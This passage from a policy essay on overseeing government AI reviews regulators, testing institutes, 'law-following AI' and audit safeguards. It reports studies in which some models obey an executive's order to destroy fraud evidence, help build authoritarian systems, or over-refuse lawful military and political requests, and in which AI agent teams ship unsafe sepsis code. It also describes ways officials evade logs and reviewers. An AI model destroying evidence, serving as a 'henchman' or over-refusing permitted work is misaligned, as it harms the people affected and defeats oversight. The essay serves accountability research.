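The new department would avoid the AEC's worst flaw, since it would regulate AI without also having to promote it. It would be more exposed to the NRC's flaw, because the public would blame it for a disaster but few people would blame it for a medicine that arrived ten years late, even though Casar himself hopes AI will bring "medical breakthroughs".

A president who sees AI as a race could also turn the department into a promoter of AI without changing the law, because the president could fire its secretary at will, like any cabinet secretary, and its expert board could only advise. The rule that ends the pause has a similar weakness, since it depends on posts being filled. A hostile president could leave them empty and prolong the pause for years, while an impatient one could quickly fill them with people who would approve everything.

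The bill has a larger gap for government AI because it is aimed at developers and very large models. Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic, so it would have fallen below any threshold based on computing power. A chartered company could also sell an approved model to an agency that then used it to reject valid benefit claims, so somebody would still have to check the agency.

### Testing without licensing

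Government institutes that only test AI are a more modest option. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute examine models for dangerous abilities, largely by agreement with the developers. Neither issues licences or runs the benefits offices or military commands that use the models.

A testing institute that can't delay products and doesn't use the models itself lacks several of the motives that caused trouble at the AEC and the NRC. It has less reason to fear blame for delays and little to lose by finding fault with a model. But testers need access, and a developer that dislikes the results can refuse to cooperate next time. An institute with no legal right to the models may therefore learn to soften the wording of its findings.

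Where Congress puts the testers also matters. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, and has "innovation" in its name, so it already has a mild version of the AEC's double mission. A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would establish CAISI in law but leave it in Commerce, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill also provides for "independent verification organizations". If these were private firms that developers chose and paid, they would have a strong incentive not to lose customers.

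An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would also have put the office in the Department of Commerce. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would put its testing programme in the Department of Energy instead. Developers could not release an advanced model without complying with the programme's demands for information, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. That would solve the problem of access, although a power to keep models off the market comes close to licensing.

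The Department of Energy has powerful computers and long experience of keeping dangerous secrets. But it also inherited the weapons and research half of the AEC, and its laboratories build and use AI. If it tested the models its own scientists relied on, a critic like Tamplin might again be working for the people who least wanted to hear the criticism.

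## Which safeguards can be built into the systems and the way they are run?

Even a well-staffed AI agency would see only a few of the instructions that officials give their systems each day. The systems could refuse some of the bad ones, and the offices that run the systems could catch others by reviewing decisions, keeping records and making sure that nobody controls a system alone.

### Software that refuses unlawful orders

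In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in government should obey their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order, and would also refuse to carry out a lawful order by illegal means. For example, if an official told it to clear a backlog of benefit appeals, it wouldn't do so by deleting them.

"Law-Following AI" uses the term "AI henchman" for a system that breaks the law whenever that helps its principal and the risk of getting caught is low enough. A henchman would obey most laws most of the time, so an agency couldn't tell from a few weeks of good behaviour whether it had bought one.

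In one example, a prison warden punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI agent isn't a "person" under the relevant law, the staff believed the note, and some states are immune from such claims.

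O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to prevent the act rather than compensate the victim. An agency would have to show that an AI agent follows the law before giving it a sensitive job, much as the FBI turns away applicants with certain convictions. They don't insist on perfect obedience to every law, since they care much more about the Constitution and the central criminal laws than about jaywalking, and they might let an AI agent take some legal risk.

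These limits would come from legislation rather than a company's principles. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, count this as a major advantage because elected legislatures pass the laws and courts settle disputes about them. Relying on legislation would answer the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. But it would not address Anthropic's main objection to mass surveillance, which was that existing law permits too much of it.

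### Whose reading of the law?

Forging a doctor's note is an easy case, but Robodebt would have been a hard one because government lawyers doubted its legality in 2014 but the Ombudsman accepted it in 2017.

An AI agent could use its own reasoning to decide what the law requires, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it across a whole department. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which O'Keefe and colleagues find more appealing because it leaves the last word to judges. But they point out that courts never hear cases on many of the rules that bind the executive. Designers would also have to stop the agent from predicting a favorable ruling because evidence would stay hidden, or from counting on a presidential pardon.

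Somebody would also have to choose a cutoff for how likely an order must be to be illegal before an AI agent refuses it. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 orders that each have a 30% chance of being illegal. With a cutoff of 50%, it carries out all 1,000, including about 300 illegal ones. With a cutoff of 10%, it refuses all of them, including about 700 lawful ones.

Critics fear that a model able to refuse requests would hold a veto over the government, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking one. Hall, who sympathizes with both sides, sets out the critics' case in *The Dictatorship Eval*. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be ordinary administration or the start of censorship, and the model often can't see enough to know which. If it refused everything that sounded open to abuse, it would be useless for most government work.

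Judges could also gain a veto over what government AI agents do. If every agent followed court rulings automatically, one trial judge with unusual views could change the behaviour of all of them overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the agents' behaviour to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Other critics fear that the software will refuse too little, because the government's own lawyers will determine what it treats as the law. The American executive branch interprets the law for itself, often through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. According to *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, nearly every administration since Gerald Ford's has accepted that these lawyers shouldn't simply approve what the president wants, but the lawyers use principles of interpretation that favour presidential power. In February 2025 Trump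 ordered executive branch employees not to present a view of the law as the government's position if it contradicts his or the attorney general's.

If the same rule applied to software, a law-following AI would follow the interpretation of the law given by the president's lawyers. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner wouldn't break the law against torture. The government later withdrew that advice. A human interrogator could have read the opinion and still refused. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require AI agents to reject a president's interpretation.

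An AI agent could refuse to do what the courts have plainly ruled out, and hold a doubtful order until a lawyer approved it in writing. The lawyer might be wrong or too eager to please, but an investigator would at least know who had made the decision.

All of this assumes that developers can make the effects of training last. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that they can, and a system that behaves lawfully during a test may not do so afterwards.

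### Do current models refuse?

In March 2026 Hall gave five models 138 requests based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a surveillance system or spreading disinformation. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, the easiest being a direct request. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

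At the hardest level, Hall asked for a routine change to a program whose purpose was plainly authoritarian, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database that gave citizens "social credit" scores. Other AI models graded the responses, and Hall hadn't yet checked a sample of the grades against human judgment, but the difference between the levels is too large for grading errors to explain. The compliance at the hardest level matters most for government, because an official who wants to abuse a system is more likely to request a software fix than to announce a plan for repression.

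An agency could make refusal even less likely by dividing the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. When a task passes from one AI agent to a second and then to a third, each may see only a harmless piece of it.

Models also differ in how they treat an openly criminal order. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive told an AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Each model faced the order ten times:

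| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Refused every time |
| Grok-4 | Refused half the time |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Refused once |
| Amazon Nova 2 and GLM 4.7 | Obeyed every time |

Ten runs is a small sample, the employer was a company rather than a government agency, and developers have released newer models since. But the spread in results shows that refusal depends heavily on the model, so an agency that wanted an obedient one could find it.

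A larger test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), gave 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, 576 requests about gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which somebody else lost power, and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from somebody. For the last kind, they refused 13.8% of requests when the victim was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. This weakness is especially relevant to government, because an official targeting one person would meet less resistance than one targeting a whole society.

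None of the requests mentioned illegal methods, and some were as ordinary as displacing a boss, so helping was often the right response. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have changed the results.

Models already refuse many requests they should accept, so developers can't just train them to refuse more. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on questions about lawful military conduct. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 answered nearly all of them, but DeepSeek R1 refused some in nine categories of military doctrine, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused some about when troops may fire. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models refused 75.4% of requests for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A model that refuses such requests may help an official enforce arbitrary demands while appearing to uphold the law.

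Refusals by AI models can also shield governments from their citizens' criticism. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. The models refused 14% of the time when the target was the government or leader of a relatively free country, and 34% of the time when the country was repressive.

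In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models political requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. They also resisted helping people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government, which is close to how Chinese censors behave. The study can't show that regulation caused this, but it gives some empirical support to the fear that software could be tuned to a government's wishes.

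Testing for refusal covers only half of the law-following proposal. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) test the other half with innocent requests that can lead to either lawful or unlawful actions under European law, for example on data protection. They keep some of the questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. A government that required proof of lawful behaviour before deployment would also need secret questions, including some written as routine requests for software fixes.

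### What human reviewers catch

Many rules on government AI rely on a person to check what the software recommends. Researchers have long worried about "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. The 2003 Iraq war gave some basis for this worry. Heavily automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft there, killing three people.

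Experimental evidence that people defer too readily to algorithms is mixed. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, ordinary citizens followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually careful.

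In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers might behave differently, but the result gives reason to doubt that a one-day course would make reviewers a better safeguard.

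A newer experiment gives less reason to rely on human review to prevent discrimination. In 2025 the European Commission's research centre reported a study of 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their review didn't remove the discrimination.

The scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do further harm by making flawed software look respectable. If a decision turns out badly, the agency can say that a person made it, and the vendor can say that its product only gave advice. The blame then falls on a junior official who had little time to review the decision and no real power to disagree.

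Green would require the agency to prove beforehand that the algorithm is suitable and that its reviewers can do their job, and then to get democratic approval. The agency could test its reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into their queue. If they caught 12 of 40, the agency would know that they had missed 70% of the planted errors. Homeland Security's inspector general tests airport screening in a similar way, and in 2015 undercover testers reportedly got banned items past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

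Agencies aren't well organised for continuous checking. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Compliance teams could veto projects, but they got involved only at certain points, such as when a project started or used new data. Once they had approved a system, generally nobody kept watching it. Some officials reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the compliance team, and busy staff saw supervising imperfect software as a burden. The six officials came from a course that Schmitz coordinated and can't represent German government, but many other organisations also stop paying attention to software once they have approved it.

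The gap matters more for an AI agent, which can take thousands of actions between approvals. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that ordinary monitoring can keep up with software this fast. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one person can supervise without tiring or missing too much. The answer depends on the work, and they would supervise irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, more strictly than the writing of drafts.

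### Two hundred checks a day

Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviewers check 200 of them at random. Each decision has a 2% chance of a check and a 98% chance of escaping one. If k decisions are wrong, the chance that reviewers see at least one of them is about

1 − 0.98ᵏ

The chance is about 87% if a programming error spoils 100 decisions (k = 100), but only about 18% if the agency uses the system to punish ten critics (k = 10).

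The difference grows with time. Reviewers will almost certainly find a programming error that persists all week, but an official may need to punish the ten critics only once. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrong decisions they see, the chances of detection fall to about 63% for the error and 10% for the punishment of the critics. A reviewer who finds one of the ten cases may also take it for an ordinary mistake, since the file contains no sign of the other nine.

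Reviewers would need to check about 2,600 decisions a day to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Checking the instructions would take less work. Software doesn't single out ten people by accident, so somebody must have given it their names or described them closely enough to find them. Ten thousand decisions may depend on a few pages of instructions, and a reviewer could read every change to those pages.

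### Two signatures, outside logs and automatic notice

The simplest protection for the instructions is to require two people to approve any change. This stops one official from quietly altering a prompt, and it also stops honest mistakes. It does little to restrain the head of the agency if both signatories are subordinates. The agency could also write a vague instruction, such as "apply current departmental guidance", and then change the guidance, which needs only one signature. Or it could declare emergencies so often that the emergency exception becomes the normal procedure.

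An outside signatory would be harder to pressure, but the *Bowsher* ruling prevents Congress from giving the job to its own auditors. The president could dismiss a signatory from elsewhere in the executive branch. For the most dangerous systems, Congress might give the job to judges. A special court already reviews the procedures that American intelligence agencies use to choose foreign surveillance targets.

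Keeping logs outside the agency prevents people and AI agents inside it from changing the record afterwards. The models that deleted evidence of fraud for their chief executive could do so because they had access to it. Neither an AI agent nor the officials who instruct it should be able to erase the log of its actions and their instructions.

The GAO could help protect secret logs from tampering without reading them. A standard program can turn a day's log into a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the log. The Pentagon could send the GAO only the hash and keep the log. If inspectors with the right clearance opened the log two years later, they could calculate the hash again and check whether it matched the GAO's copy.

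A hash can prove that a log hasn't changed, but not that it was complete. A self-interested agency could give sensitive instructions by phone, run sensitive work on a second, unlogged system, or record so much trivia that nobody finds the important entries. The Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon to record how it chooses targets, but who holds those records matters just as much.

Overseers also need to know when to investigate. In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report wrongdoing to Congress on its own, update committees in real time, and comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. This would partly make up for the loss of human leakers whose jobs are automated, and it would make wrongdoing much harder to hide, but nobody has shown that such a system works.

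It is hard to decide what should trigger a notice. If a system making 10,000 decisions a day wrongly reported 0.5% of them, a committee would get 50 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop reading them. Simple events make better triggers: somebody changed the instructions, switched off a log, waived a rule or overrode a refusal. Software can detect these without judging anyone's motives.

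An agency could still weaken automatic notice by narrowly defining the events that trigger it, classifying the notices, or making hundreds of trivial changes to hide an important one. Notices that went only to a committee run by the president's party might achieve nothing. Sending them to both parties' senior members and to an inspector general would take almost no extra effort, and would make it harder for anyone to claim they hadn't known.

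### A named person who can act

When an agency, a vendor and a reviewer each control part of a system, each can assume that somebody else is checking the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar among AI agents. They asked either one AI agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Catching that many would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

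In each team, an AI agent acting as manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single AI agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm if they noticed it. Differences in testing the program, noticing the harm and fixing it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

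Srinivasan and colleagues found that it helped to name one AI programmer on a team as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Adding a written statement of the safety goals raised the gain to about 32 points. Most of the more obvious remedies didn't work reliably. These included having the agents review one another's work, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and making programmers report concerns to the manager.

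The same combination helped less consistently in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. In that task, the gap between teams and single AI agents was smaller, and shirked responsibility explained less of it. All the models came from Anthropic, and the teams were cooperative, with no boss who wanted the safety lead to fail.

If the person named as responsible for an AI system has no power to stop it, the agency has only named someone convenient to blame. An agency could also weaken the role by giving it to a junior official, making one person responsible for 40 systems, or choosing someone whose promotion depends on keeping the software running. OMB's advice on who should accept the risks of an AI system comes close to the last of these.

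Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. In these teams, they put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command and gave it explicit authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model that had shown the clearest gap, these teams scored higher on ethics than a single AI agent. For an agency, the equivalent would be an official who can read the system's instructions and logs, can switch it off, and doesn't report to the manager who wants to keep it running.
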